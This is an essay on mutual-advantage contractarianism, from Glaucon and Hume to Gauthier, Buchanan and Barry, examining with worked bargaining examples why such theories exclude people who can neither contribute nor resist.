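# Mutual-Advantage Contractarianism and Those Who Cannot Contribute or Resist

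## Justice as a bargain and the conditions under which it applies

Justice as mutual advantage is the view that the rules of justice are those that benefit each self-interested party when people generally follow them. On this view, people refrain from stealing, cheating and killing because each of them does better when everyone refrains than when no one does. The idea appears in ancient Greek philosophy. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume gave it its best-known early modern forms, and the philosopher David Gauthier gave it its most complete modern form in 1986. The view is attractive because it offers even a selfish person a reason to be just. But if justice is a bargain, it is unclear what the parties owe to someone who has nothing to offer them and no means of resisting them.

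Hobbes and Gauthier belong to contractarianism, the family of contract theories that derives moral rules from agreement among self-interested agents. Contractualism, which descends from Immanuel Kant, starts from respect for persons and looks for principles that one could justify to each of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* treats Gauthier, Jan Narveson and the economist James Buchanan as the model contractarians, and John Rawls and Thomas Scanlon as the model contractualists.

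### Glaucon and Hobbes

In the second book of Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), Glaucon presents the argument as what other people say. He does not believe it and wants Socrates to refute it. According to the argument, doing wrong benefits the wrongdoer, but the victim loses more than the wrongdoer gains. People who have both done and suffered wrong, and who cannot do it without suffering it, therefore agree neither to do wrong nor to suffer it, and they call the terms of their agreement just. Justice is then a compromise between the best position, which is to do wrong and get away with it, and the worst, which is to suffer wrong with no power of revenge.

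Glaucon says that anyone strong enough to do wrong safely has no reason to join the compact and would be mad to do so. He illustrates the point with a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges of Lydia, who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon argues that a just man and an unjust man would behave alike if each had such a ring.

The story is about people who are too strong for the compact. People can also be too weak for it, though Glaucon does not discuss this. Each party joins by giving up a power to wrong the others, and a person who never had that power has nothing to give up.

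Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are nearly equal in ability, which would leave almost nobody too strong or too weak for justice to apply. Some men are stronger or quicker than others, but he thought the differences matter little because even the weakest can kill the strongest "by secret machination or by confederacy with others". He thought minds were more equal still, since prudence comes from experience and everyone gains experience with time. Under this rough equality, no one is so strong as to have nothing to gain or fear from others. Hobbes treats it first as a cause of conflict. Equal ability produces equal hope, so two people who want the same thing become enemies, and each has a reason to strike first. Where no common power keeps everyone in awe, there is war, and in that war nothing is unjust. The way out is a rule of reason that a person should give up his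 right to all things when others do the same, and keep only as much liberty against them as he would allow them against himself.

Hobbes held that giving up a right is a voluntary act, and that people always act voluntarily for some good to themselves. A person therefore gives up a right in exchange for another right, or for some other benefit he hopes to get. If the other side gives up nothing, he has no reason to give up anything, and would only make himself prey. This condition excludes hardly anyone so long as everyone is dangerous, but that assumption fits adults who can plot and join forces, which newborns cannot do. Hobbes also thought it reasonable for a man who fears his neighbours to master as many of them as he can, until he sees no power left that could endanger him. By the same reasoning, a ruler who succeeded in this would have little to gain from a pact with the people he had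 mastered.

### Hume's weaker creatures

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argued that public utility is the sole origin of justice. To support this, he changed one feature of human life at a time and asked whether rules of property would still serve any purpose. He treated a degree of equality in power as one of the conditions necessary for justice to apply, rather than assuming that people are equal in power.

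If nature supplied everything anyone could want, no one would bother to divide goods into mine and yours, just as no one now claims to own the air. If everyone cared about everyone else as much as about himself, property would also lapse, as it nearly does in close families. The rules also give way under extreme scarcity or lawlessness. After a shipwreck, or in a starving city under siege, people may take what keeps them alive, and a good man who falls among ruffians may arm himself with any sword he can seize, whoever owns it. Ordinary life lies between these cases. People favor themselves and their friends but can learn the advantages of fair conduct, and nature gives them little freely but a good deal in return for work. Philosophers, following Rawls, call these conditions the circumstances of justice.

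Hume then turned to power, imagining rational creatures who live among us but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He thought the "laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could hold no property against us. Our dealings with them would be "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other" rather than society, which supposes some equality. His reason, as throughout the section, is that restraint would bring no advantage, because using such power over them never brings us any inconvenience.

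The creatures can reason. They have possessions we might want, and they can carry out orders, so they may well be useful. They lack only the ability to make us worse off for mistreating them.

Hume wrote that the case plainly describes our situation with regard to animals. He added that the superiority of "civilized Europeans" over "barbarous Indians" had tempted Europeans to imagine themselves in the same position towards Native Americans, and had made them throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The word "imagine" suggests that he thought the Europeans were mistaken, but he did not explain why. If Native Americans could make Europeans suffer for their conduct, the Europeans were mistaken about power, and justice applied all along. If they could not, Hume's principle implies that the Europeans were inhumane but not unjust. The economist Robert Sugden (2019), in *Hume's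 theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, reads Hume as clearly uncomfortable with this case, and finds it hard to know how he would have supported the charge that the Europeans were unjust as well as inhumane.

Hume's other case is women. In many nations, he observed, men had reduced women to something like slavery and denied them all property, and men acting together everywhere have the bodily force to keep up this "severe tyranny". Yet women commonly manage to "break the confederacy" through charm and address, and so come to share in the rights of society. Hume disapproved of the tyranny, but he explained women's escape from it by their bargaining power. Hobbes had relied on confederacy to make the weak a match for the strong. In Hume's example the strong combine and the weak gain their rights by dividing them, which would not help a group that could not divide its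 masters.

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid objected in *Morals* (1788) that Hume's creatures lose their rights only because they have no power to defend themselves, which makes power the source of right, as it was for Hobbes. Reid also thought Hume was inconsistent, because elsewhere Hume rested justice on its usefulness to ourselves or to others, and just treatment would obviously be very useful to the creatures. Hume could call justice useless in their case only by ignoring its usefulness to them. This is a fair complaint against an argument from *public* utility, but a theorist who takes mutual advantage as the test can accept it without revising the theory. On that test, the bargain fails because the strong gain nothing from rules that protect the weak, however much the weak would gain.

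### What Rawls kept and what he changed

John Rawls, who revived contract theory in the second half of the twentieth century, kept much of this picture of when justice applies. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) described self-interested parties who can benefit from cooperation because their needs are similar or complementary. They are also equal enough in power and ability that normally none can dominate the others. He placed this account in a tradition that runs from the Greek Sophists and Glaucon through Epicurus to Hobbes and Hume. That tradition treats justice as a pact between egoists and holds that its stability depends on a balance of power.

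Rawls broke with the tradition over how the parties settle the terms. He criticised the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite's analysis of two neighbours, Matthew, who plays the trumpet, and Luke, who plays the piano. Matthew would rather they both played at once than have silence, while Luke would rather have silence. Matthew therefore has less to fear if they fail to agree, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings of play to Luke's 17. Rawls added that if Matthew were a drummer who did not care whether Luke played, and Luke a violinist who played sonatas, the same method would let Matthew play as often as he liked. He concluded that "to each according to his threat advantage" is hardly a principle of fairness. In Rawls's own theory, the parties must commit in advance to principles for judging every later complaint, without knowing which principles will suit them.

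Rawls later tightened this into the veil of ignorance, behind which the parties do not know their class, wealth, talents or strength. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they still know that moderate scarcity and limited altruism hold in their society, but they know nothing about themselves that they could use as a threat.

Rawls removed bargaining power from the choice of principles but kept the idea of cooperation in his account of whom the principles are for. Sugden quotes a late passage in which Rawls describes society as a fair system of cooperation, then puts aside "for the time being" people whose disabilities are so severe that they cannot be cooperating members in the usual sense. In the same discussion, Rawls warned that we should not expect any account of justice to cover every case of right and wrong.

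### What the parties divide

Three terms from bargaining theory make the problem more exact. Suppose two bakers, Ana and Ben, each clear £100 a day alone, but would clear £260 together if they shared an oven and a delivery van. The no-interaction baseline is what each would have if the other were absent, here £100. The cooperative surplus is the extra amount they produce by cooperating, here £60. The disagreement point is what each ends up with if they reach no agreement. If each would then simply go back to working alone, the disagreement point is the same as the baseline, and an equal division of the gains leaves each with £130.

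Suppose Ben can park across Ana's gate at no cost to himself, cutting her takings to £40, and will do so unless they reach an agreement. The no-interaction baseline is unchanged, but the disagreement point is now £40 for Ana and £100 for Ben, so agreeing would gain them £120 in total. If they split that gain equally, Ana gets £100, the same as if Ben did not exist, and Ben gets £160, which gives him the whole surplus over the no-interaction baseline.

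Contractarians normally forbid force and fraud in making the agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a prudential reason: a party who agrees under threat of violence is no more secure than she was in the state of nature. The same entry concedes that there is a fine line between coercing someone with violence and letting the prospect of poverty persuade her to accept a bad deal.

Clara, a third neighbour, is too ill to bake and could not block anybody's gate. With her in the partnership the takings are still £260, so whatever she receives reduces what Ana and Ben get. She is a non-contributor, someone whose inclusion takes more from the others than it brings them.

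Clara does gain from almost any set of rules if the alternative is having no rules at all. Sugden finds this comparison in Hume and calls it the no-rule baseline. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf, whose version Sugden discusses, describes it as a free-for-all in which everyone tries to gain at the others' expense without even prudent restraint. Clara would do very badly in those conditions. Ana and Ben also gain from having rules, but they can get nearly all of that benefit from rules that bind them only towards each other.

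### Contribution and resistance

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a party to the contract must be able to contribute to the social product "or at least to threaten to destabilize it". A person can have either ability without the other.

| | Can resist | Cannot resist |
|---|---|---|
| Can contribute | A full party to the bargain: dockworkers who unload ships and can also strike | Open to exploitation: a farm labourer abroad whose employer holds her passport |
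| Cannot contribute | Bought off: raiders who produce nothing for a kingdom but take payment to stay away | No claim under the bargain: a person with advanced dementia |

Writers do not always have the same people in mind. In a definition quoted by Sugden, Vanderschraaf counts as vulnerable those who are "unable through their own efforts to contribute to the cooperative surplus", and he lists infants, young children, old people with dementia and people with severe disabilities from birth. Hume's test was whether the creatures he described could resist. If they can work, they can contribute, and so they belong with the farm labourer rather than with the people on Vanderschraaf's list.

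Her case shows why productive work alone gives weak protection. Work gives a person bargaining power when she can withhold it. If her employer can compel it, he has a reason to keep her fit for work and no self-interested reason to offer more. The raiders contribute no work, but they can bargain by threatening harm.

What the raiders and the labourer each get depends heavily on the starting point. If the parties measure gains from a disagreement point that includes threats, the raiders get something for holding off, and the labourer gets little more than her keep. If they measure gains from the no-interaction baseline, the raiders have no claim, because the kingdom would be better off without them, while the labourer can claim a share of what her work adds.

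Neither starting point helps the person with dementia. She adds nothing to the surplus and poses no threat, so the others lose nothing if they ignore her. In this sense she is dispensable, a word that describes her economic position and implies nothing about her worth. Most infants grow out of this position, many old people enter it, and AI could put healthy adults in it if it supplied both the labour and the force for which the powerful have always needed other people. The vulnerability objection is that justice as mutual advantage denies its protection to those who need it most. Vanderschraaf, who defends the mutual-advantage tradition, agrees that a theory that gives the vulnerable none of the advantages of justice is "no proper account of justice at all".

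## Gauthier's bargaining theory and whom it leaves out

Gauthier openly acknowledged that his theory left some people outside justice. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) defended the traditional view of morality as a rational and impartial constraint on the pursuit of one's own interest. Economists and other social scientists, however, take rational conduct to be whatever best serves the agent's interest, which makes a constraint on self-interest look irrational.

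Gauthier's argument does not require the sceptic to accept any moral premise. The parties need not care about one another or agree on what makes a life good. They bargain without a veil of ignorance, so each knows her own talents and property. If the argument works, even a person who is indifferent to everyone else has a reason to deal justly, because she gains from the rules she has to obey. A theory that begins from equal respect gives her less reason to do so if she does not already respect other people.

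### Why it can pay to keep an agreement

Hobbes's character the Fool asks why he should keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit him more. Hobbes's political remedy was a sovereign strong enough to punish cheats. Gauthier wanted a moral answer, in which people hold themselves to their agreements. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) treats this aim as central to Gauthier's work.

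Suppose two farmers each promise to help with the other's harvest. If both help, each gets a payoff of 2. If neither helps, each gets 1. If only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 3. Whatever the other does, each farmer gains 1 by breaking the promise. Two farmers who maximize their own payoffs will therefore both break it and get 1 each, though both could have had 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier thinks cooperation almost inevitably runs into it.

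Gauthier's solution is to choose a disposition instead of choosing each act. A straightforward maximizer does whatever serves her best on each occasion. A constrained maximizer keeps fair agreements with people she expects to keep theirs, even when she could gain by cheating, but does not extend this restraint to anyone else. Other constrained maximizers will cooperate with her and avoid the straightforward maximizer, so over a lifetime she can gain more from her restraint than she loses.

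This requires that people can tell the two dispositions apart. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning others can read their dispositions better than chance but not infallibly. Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers, who recognise one another and cooperate in 80 per cent of their meetings. A straightforward maximizer fools and exploits a constrained maximizer in 20 per cent of theirs. With the farmers' payoffs, and no cooperation in the other encounters, constrained maximizers average 1.3 and straightforward maximizers 1.2. If straightforward maximizers succeed in 40 per cent of these meetings instead, the averages are 1.2 and 1.4, so straightforward maximizers do better.

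More generally, let *r* be the proportion of constrained maximizers, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other, and *q* the chance that a cheat succeeds against one of them. With these payoffs, constraint has a higher expected payoff than cheating when *p*/*q* is greater than (*r* + 1)/*r*. When half the population is constrained, constrained maximizers must recognise one another more than three times as often as cheats fool them. When nearly everyone is constrained, the ratio need only be a little over two.

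Many critics doubt that an action is rational just because it follows from a rational disposition. It may be rational to become someone who keeps promises, but still irrational to keep a particular promise once the other side has done its part and cheating would be safe. Uzan-Milofsky argues that people naturally follow self-interest when it conflicts with mutual interest, and that Gauthier's calculation is too weak a motive to change that.

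Even if Gauthier is right about this step, the argument is limited. It gives a person reason to deal fairly with those whose cooperation she wants and who could refuse it if they distrusted her. She loses nothing if people who have no cooperation to withhold distrust her, unless her treatment of them leads useful partners to distrust her too.

### The Lockean proviso

A constrained maximizer keeps only agreements that are close to fair, a policy Gauthier called narrow compliance. In *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, Koons (1994) thought the book broke new ground in applying game theory to the question of whether justice is rational. But he proposed amending the definition of narrow compliance to solve a problem that Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman had found. Under either definition, Gauthier needed an account of fairness that did not rely on prior moral beliefs, and part of that account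 concerns where the bargaining starts.

In his summary of the book's seventh chapter, Gauthier (1986) rejects two starting points for bargaining because both let people profit in the bargain from having taken advantage of others before it. James Buchanan started from the outcome of non-cooperative interaction, in which each party has whatever he can make, seize and defend. John Harsanyi started from the threat point, which also counts the harm each side could threaten to do if talks failed.

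His alternative is the Lockean proviso, which he adapted from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke. Locke had allowed people to take unowned land if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Gauthier's version, which Lehning (1990) quotes in *Right constraints?*, forbids a person to better her situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. I worsen your situation if I leave you worse off than you could have expected to be in my absence, so bargaining starts from the no-interaction baseline.

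Gauthier also distinguished worsening someone's situation from failing to better it. If I push you into a river, I worsen your situation, since you would have stayed dry without me. If you fall in by yourself and I walk past, I only fail to improve it. The proviso therefore protects people against robbery and assault but never entitles them to receive help, even if they depend on care. An infant whose only carer walks away is no worse off than if the carer had never been there, so on this test the carer has not worsened the infant's situation.

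The proviso also permits some harm. Gauthier describes people upstream who dump their waste in a river and kill the fish on which people downstream depend. If the two groups have no dealings, the dumping does not violate the proviso, because the upstream people would do the same if nobody lived downstream and so gain nothing from their victims' presence. Once the groups begin to trade or cooperate, each must compensate the other for the harm it causes.

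Gauthier built a set of rights from this rule. I would have my body and abilities if you were absent, and you would not have the use of them, so you may not take them over for your own benefit. The same goes for what I produce by my own work. People may also take exclusive possession of land and goods, provided that others end up at least as well off as before. Lehning objects to the last step, arguing that the supply of land is largely fixed. Gauthier himself said that where all goods are in fixed supply, each person should take only an equal share, so by his own reasoning people should begin with equal shares of land.

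Gauthier argued for accepting the proviso because people do not willingly keep bargains that start from theft. If you seize what I have made and then propose a deal, he wrote, "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply" (quoted in the blog post *24. Morals by Agreement*, 2009). He allowed that people often go along with an unfair arrangement because it is better than nothing, but without accepting it as fair.

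### Sharing the gains

Suppose A, working alone, produces 20 sacks of grain a season and B produces 10. Together they produce 60. The proviso sets the starting payoffs at 20 and 10, which leaves a cooperative surplus of 30 to divide.

Gauthier's rule for dividing it is minimax relative concession. Each party first claims the most she could get without leaving the other worse off than at the start. A claims 50, which would leave B with 10, and B claims 40, which would leave A with 20. The claims add up to 90, so somebody has to give way. A party's relative concession is the proportion of her possible gain that she gives up:

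relative concession = (ideal payoff − payoff received) ÷ (ideal payoff − starting payoff)

The parties choose the outcome in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible. If A received 40 and B 20, A would concede 10 of a possible gain of 30, or one third, and B would concede 20 of 30, or two thirds. B would object that the largest concession would be smaller under another division. If A received 35 and B 25, each would concede 15 of 30, or one half. Any other division of the 60 sacks would require one of them to concede more than half, so this division is the solution.

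When the parties can divide a single good as they like, the rule splits the surplus equally. Gauthier stated it in proportions because the benefits of cooperation are often harder to compare. If one party could gain at most 40 units of satisfaction and the other at most 10, the proportions still make sense even if nobody knows whether their units are equivalent.

Bargaining skill makes no difference to the result in Gauthier's theory, because an ideally rational self in effect represents each person in the bargaining. Lehning finds this arbitrary, since Gauthier makes people equal in that one ability but lets them keep every other natural advantage. The theory would still exclude a person with a severe cognitive disability, because her advocate, though as able as anyone else's, would have no contribution to offer on her behalf.

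For the same reason, being unable to make or understand a promise does not by itself exclude anyone from the agreement. Eggers, in *Applied ethics*, points out that the agreement is purely hypothetical for modern contractarians such as Gauthier. Small children and comatose patients therefore do not fall outside morality just because they cannot expressly consent. On Gauthier's theory, their inclusion depends on whether others could expect to benefit from it.

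### When B has less to offer

Suppose B's skills lose their value, and the two farmers together now produce 32 sacks instead of 60. The surplus falls from 30 to 2, and minimax relative concession gives A 21 and B 11. If the surplus falls to 0, A keeps 20 and B keeps 10. Each party's ideal payoff then equals the starting payoff, so the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. B has no claim on anything A produces, however badly B needs it.

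B still has 10 sacks, and A may want them. If A can take them without risk or loss, A's total is 30. The table compares that total with what A would get by cooperating.

| Surplus from cooperation | A's share | B's share | A's total after robbing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35 | 25 | 30 |
| 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 21 | 11 | 30 |
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Robbery becomes the better choice for A as soon as the surplus falls below 20. B can still contribute a good deal at that point, so if people choose only from prudence, a person can lose her protection long before she becomes useless. If B can fight back, A must also subtract the losses from the fight, and robbery may no longer be the better choice. B then contributes by leaving A in peace as well as by working.

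Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, points out that most vulnerable people contribute something, but less than they need to survive. If someone could produce 3 sacks with equipment and care that used up 8, her partners would lose 5 by including her, even if she gave them everything she produced.

Gauthier accepted this result and counted animals, the unborn and people he called "congenitally handicapped and defective" as "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". The unborn raise a further problem, which he tried to solve by appealing to the overlap between generations.

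Early in the book, Gauthier had already observed that modern medicine makes it possible to transfer more and more benefits to people who lower the average level of well-being. In a note, he explained that the main difficulty was care for disabled people, not for the aged, who had paid for their benefits with earlier work. He thought it a euphemism to speak of enabling disabled people to lead productive lives when the services they need cost more than anything they could produce, and said that such talk concealed "an issue which, understandably, no one wants to face".

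Gauthier did not require people to contribute at every moment, as his treatment of the aged shows. A retired farmer can claim a pension as the later part of an exchange she entered when she was strong. A person with a severe disability from birth has made no earlier contribution, and no one can expect a later one. If a mother looks after her disabled son, she does so out of love, which gives strangers no reason to share the cost of his care.

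Gauthier even had a reason to regard a compulsory transfer to such a person as unjust. He defined justice as the disposition not to take advantage of others, as a free-rider or a parasite. He thought Rawls's theory treated talents as a common asset and so made the talented serve the less talented, which he called giving free rides. Lehning replies that Rawls never made anyone's talents into collective property. In Rawls's theory, talented people may keep a larger share as long as the arrangement also benefits the worst off, so both sides gain. This reply defends Rawls against the charge of licensing parasites, but it relies on reciprocity between people who all take part in cooperation.

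Gauthier made an allowance for people whose low contribution is the fault of society. Lehning quotes his example of a social structure that encourages men to develop abilities and represses the same abilities in women. Gauthier called such a structure unfair because it does not relate benefits to what each person would have contributed with similar opportunities and encouragement. A woman whose society bars her from medicine can therefore complain that she would have been a good doctor. The allowance does not cover someone who could not have contributed much under any fair arrangement.

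### Where the proviso stops

The proviso appears to forbid A to take B's 10 sacks even when B has nothing to contribute, because taking them would make A better off and leave B worse off than if A did not exist. But Gauthier accepted the proviso because it makes voluntary cooperation possible, and here there is no cooperation to protect.

Gauthier drew this conclusion himself, writing that without the prospect of agreement and society there would be no morality and "the proviso would have no rationale". Lehning also reads the theory as one that grounds rights in the prospect of mutual advantage. B's right to the 10 sacks therefore depends on the expectation that A and B, or at least people in their position, will gain from dealing with each other.

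If a third party, C, sees A rob B and cannot tell why A chose B, C may worry about being next and refuse to trade with A. That risk gives A a good reason to spare B. The reason is much weaker when everybody knows that A robs only those who can neither contribute nor resist, because C can do both and so has little cause for alarm.

Gauthier's parable of the masters and slaves shows that people who can contribute are not always safe either. The masters live on the labour of slaves whom they control by force. Using force burdens the masters and hurts the slaves, so both sides could gain from a bargain in which the masters put away their whips and the slaves go on serving them voluntarily. But once the whips are gone, the former slaves have no reason to continue, since they would have agreed to serve only because the masters were already coercing them.

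The farmers' example shows how the starting point affects the division. Suppose A enslaves B and forces B to work, and the two still produce 60 sacks. A spends 10 on guards, leaves B 10 to live on, and keeps 40. If they bargain from there, they can save the 10 spent on guards, and splitting that gain equally would give A 45 and B 15. Bargaining from the proviso's baseline would instead give A 35 and B 25. Once freed, B would have good reason to reject the first bargain and hold out for the second.

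But A would then have no reason to free B, since slavery brings A 40 sacks and fair cooperation only 35. Slavery becomes the worse choice for A once the guards cost more than 15 sacks. If they cost 20, A keeps only 30. If better weapons then cut the cost to 5, A keeps 45, and slavery is again more profitable than cooperation. B's productivity stays the same throughout, and only the cost of controlling B changes.

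Gauthier discussed this possibility. In his summary of the chapter, he says that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable, and that it depends on ideologies, entrenched historical factors and unequal technology, all of which undermine the equal rationality of the parties. For example, a belief in their own inferiority may keep slaves obedient when force alone would fail, and the arrangement is likely to break down when they stop believing it. An advantage in weapons is different, because slaves who understand their situation perfectly well may still be unable to escape it.

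*24. Morals by Agreement* reads Gauthier as conceding, at the end of the chapter, that people with a large technological advantage may find it rational to coerce others instead of cooperating with them, and as concluding that the proviso applies only between equals. The post adds that the same reasoning would apply to governments, which Gauthier does not seem to have considered. Because a government has far more force than any of its citizens, it would be rational for it to coerce people in ways that would be irrational for a private person.

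Other passages in the book support this reading. Lehning quotes Gauthier's statement that "Morals arise in and from the rational agreement of equals". Near the beginning, Gauthier remarks that people benefit from horses without cooperating with them. He adds that when parties are unequal, one may do best by coercing the other, and on his theory it "would have no reason to refrain". We may still condemn the coercion, but he thinks reason supports doing so only where both sides stand to benefit.

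So the proviso restrains people who want each other's willing cooperation and cannot easily get the same benefits by force. For everyone else, Gauthier's position is close to Hume's on the weaker creatures, except that Gauthier could not appeal to humanity, as Hume did, because he was looking for constraints that bind even people without sympathy.

### Buchanan's bargain between unequals

In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan started the bargain from the outcome of anarchy, a starting point Gauthier rejected. Under anarchy, people divide their efforts between producing goods, stealing them and defending them, until no one can gain by dividing their efforts differently. Buchanan called the result the natural distribution. It shows what each person could expect without an agreement, but it gives no one any rights. Because theft and defence waste effort, everyone can gain from a disarmament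 contract in which each recognises what the others hold.

Strong people have less to fear from anarchy, so they can demand better terms. Buchanan concluded that if the strong are able to kill the weak or dominate them completely, the agreement may resemble a slave contract, in which the weak produce goods for the strong and keep a little more than bare subsistence. The weak consent because anarchy would leave them with even less.

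Buchanan did not want such a society. His ideal, quoted in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, was a social order in which "no person exerts power over another". The same article argues that he could have added a right of exit to his theory to distinguish free exchange from exchange under threat. In the farmers' case, a right of exit would let B leave and go back to producing 10 sacks alone, much as the proviso would. But if all rights come from the contract, the weak would have to bargain for this one, and the strong would want a lot in return.

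The choice between the two theories depends on whether bargains have to be stable. Gauthier can say that Buchanan's slave contract will last only as long as the force behind it, because the weak will break it at the first opportunity. Buchanan can answer that force sometimes lasts a long time, and that the strong have no reason to sign an agreement that ignores it. Both arguments have merit, and both depend on how hard it is in practice to keep people down. Neither theory helps people who have no labour to offer, because Gauthier's parties have no reason to include them and Buchanan's strong have no reason even to enslave them.

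### Whether the starting point assumes rights

Vanderschraaf objects that Gauthier's baseline tacitly assumes natural rights. It gives B a claim to 10 sacks, and to freedom from A's violence, before anyone has agreed to anything. If Gauthier needs such claims to get fair results, he has assumed part of the morality he promised to derive.

Gauthier wrote, in a sentence Lehning quotes, that "Rights provide the starting point for, and not the outcome of, agreement". Lehning asks why the parties do not bargain over these rights as well, and concludes that Gauthier's defence of the proviso comes closer to begging the question than to proving his case. Uzan-Milofsky makes a similar complaint about Gauthier's idea of rationality. His bargainers are "fully rational" only when they pursue mutual advantage, which in her view gives them equal bargaining power and builds impartiality into the theory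 from the start.

Gauthier's defence is that rational agents recognise these rights because otherwise no one would cooperate willingly, and everyone would lose the gains. The rights are not natural in the usual sense of belonging to people merely because they are human. He also argued that a person choosing principles without knowing who she was would choose the proviso, because it lets people pursue their own interests and stops anyone from benefiting herself by making others worse off. But this second argument adds little by itself. Lehning points out that Gauthier's ideal chooser reasons as someone who knows that she has an identity and natural talents, and wants her rewards to reflect them. Someone who took seriously the chance of having no marketable talents might choose differently.

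This dispute matters for people who cannot contribute. If Gauthier's defence succeeds, B's rights depend on the expected gains from cooperation and end when those gains do. If Vanderschraaf is right, B may keep those rights even when B can no longer benefit anyone, because they never depended on B's usefulness. The theory would then protect B from robbery and violence, but Gauthier could no longer claim that it persuades the sceptic without a moral premise. It would still not entitle B to food or care, since the proviso forbids only making people worse off.

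### Gauthier's revision of 2013

Gauthier changed his mind about much of the theory. By Uzan-Milofsky's account, he stopped defending *Morals by Agreement* in 1993, though he still treated it as central to his thinking. He came to believe that the right model for the Fool's challenge was the assurance game, not the prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, each party prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, and the main problem is trust.

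In "Twenty-Five On", a 2013 article in *Ethics*, Gauthier gave up the idea that morality comes from a bargain between maximizers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the parties are now rational cooperators who look for a Pareto-optimal outcome, one in which nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. They are still self-interested, but Gauthier changed his account of what is rational for them, and held that they should not leave any benefits of cooperation unused.

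He also replaced minimax relative concession with a principle he called maximin proportionate gain. A party's cooperative minimum is what she has if she gets none of the benefits of cooperation, and her cooperative maximum is what she has if she gets all of them. Her proportionate gain is the part of that difference she actually receives:

proportionate gain = (payoff received − cooperative minimum) ÷ (cooperative maximum − cooperative minimum)

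The parties choose the outcome in which the smallest proportionate gain is as large as possible. In the original example, A's minimum is 20 sacks and maximum is 50. With 35 sacks, A's proportionate gain is 15 out of 30, or one half. B's is also one half with 25 sacks. The answer is the same as before because, with the same starting point and maximum, the new fraction is 1 minus the old one. Gauthier had already stated his principle in terms of relative benefit in 1986.

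The revision still excludes everyone the earlier theory left out. When B adds nothing, B's maximum and minimum are both 10, so the new fraction is also zero divided by zero. The search for Pareto-optimal outcomes does not oblige A to help either. If A gave B 5 of her 20 sacks, A would be worse off, so the gift would not be an improvement for everyone. Gauthier wrote in the same article that keeping to principles people would have agreed on brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. But people who join such an association for their own benefit can refuse to admit someone who would take more from them than she contributes.

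The new idea of rationality could make a small difference to harm that benefits nobody. Suppose A could burn B's 10 sacks and gain nothing by it. A maximizer who did not care about B would have no reason to burn them or to spare them. Someone looking for a Pareto-optimal outcome would spare them, because that makes B better off at no cost to A, but only if she already counted B among the people whose payoffs matter. Pareto-optimality also would not rule out A taking the sacks, since B could not then get them back without making A worse off.

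## Barry's objection and his case for impartiality

Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, argued for nearly twenty years that a bargain among self-interested people cannot supply a theory of justice. He began in "Circumstances of Justice and Future Generations" (in *Obligations to Future Generations*, Sikora and Barry 1978) by attacking the view that justice applies only under the conditions Hume described. In *Theories of Justice* (1989), he traced two traditions, one that bases justice on mutual advantage and another that bases it on impartiality. He built his own theory on impartiality in *Justice as Impartiality* (1995).

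### The pianist and the trumpeter

*Theories of Justice* opens with the two musicians whom Rawls had used to attack the idea of threat advantage. They come from a lecture by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who wanted to show in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955) that moral philosophy could settle a practical dispute. Luke, the pianist, and Matthew, the trumpeter, live in adjoining flats. According to The Spectator's *The Calculus of Happiness* (1955), each has one free hour a day, at the same time, and the walls let through anything louder than conversation.

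Matthew, unlike Luke, prefers the din of both playing at once to silence. The scores below fit these preferences and lead to Braithwaite's answer.

| What happens in the hour | Luke's score | Matthew's score | Matthew's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Only Luke plays | 35 | 12 | −23 |
| Only Matthew plays | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Neither plays | 10 | 4 | −6 |

The calculation needs a common unit, so that one point for Luke is worth the same as one point for Matthew. In his *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Suppes (1958) explains how Braithwaite chose it. Each man has a cautious strategy, which guarantees him as much as possible, and another that keeps his neighbour's payoff as low as possible. Braithwaite assumed that each would gain equally by switching from the first to the second while his neighbour stayed cautious. Suppes admired the lecture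 but doubted that two quarrelling bachelors would care about the geometrical arguments for this assumption.

Next, Braithwaite asked what would happen if each man tried only to do well relative to the other. Whatever the other does, Matthew increases his lead by playing, and Luke reduces it by playing. So both play every evening, and Matthew comes out 3 points ahead.

Both men much prefer taking turns to this outcome, so the arbitrator keeps Matthew's lead at 3 and raises both scores as far as possible. If Matthew plays alone on 26 evenings out of 43 and Luke on the other 17, Matthew's average lead is (26 × 20 − 17 × 23) ÷ 43, which is 3. Luke averages about 26 points instead of 5, and Matthew about 29 instead of 8.

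Matthew's nine extra evenings come almost entirely from his tolerance of noise. We can see this by swapping the scores one man gives to "both play" and "neither plays" while keeping everything else the same.

| Who prefers the din to silence | Matthew's evenings | Luke's evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Only Matthew | 26 | 17 |
| Neither man | 22 | 21 |
| Only Luke | 17 | 26 |

The two men enjoy their own playing, and each other's, as much in every row. The rows differ only in how badly each man would suffer if talks broke down.

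Barry regards terms of this kind as a truce. Each side in a truce accepts the terms because it prefers them to more fighting, and neither has to think them fair. The terms reflect the damage each side could do. Rawls made a similar distinction in 1958, when he accepted game theory as an account of how amoral egoists might behave but rejected it as an analysis of fairness.

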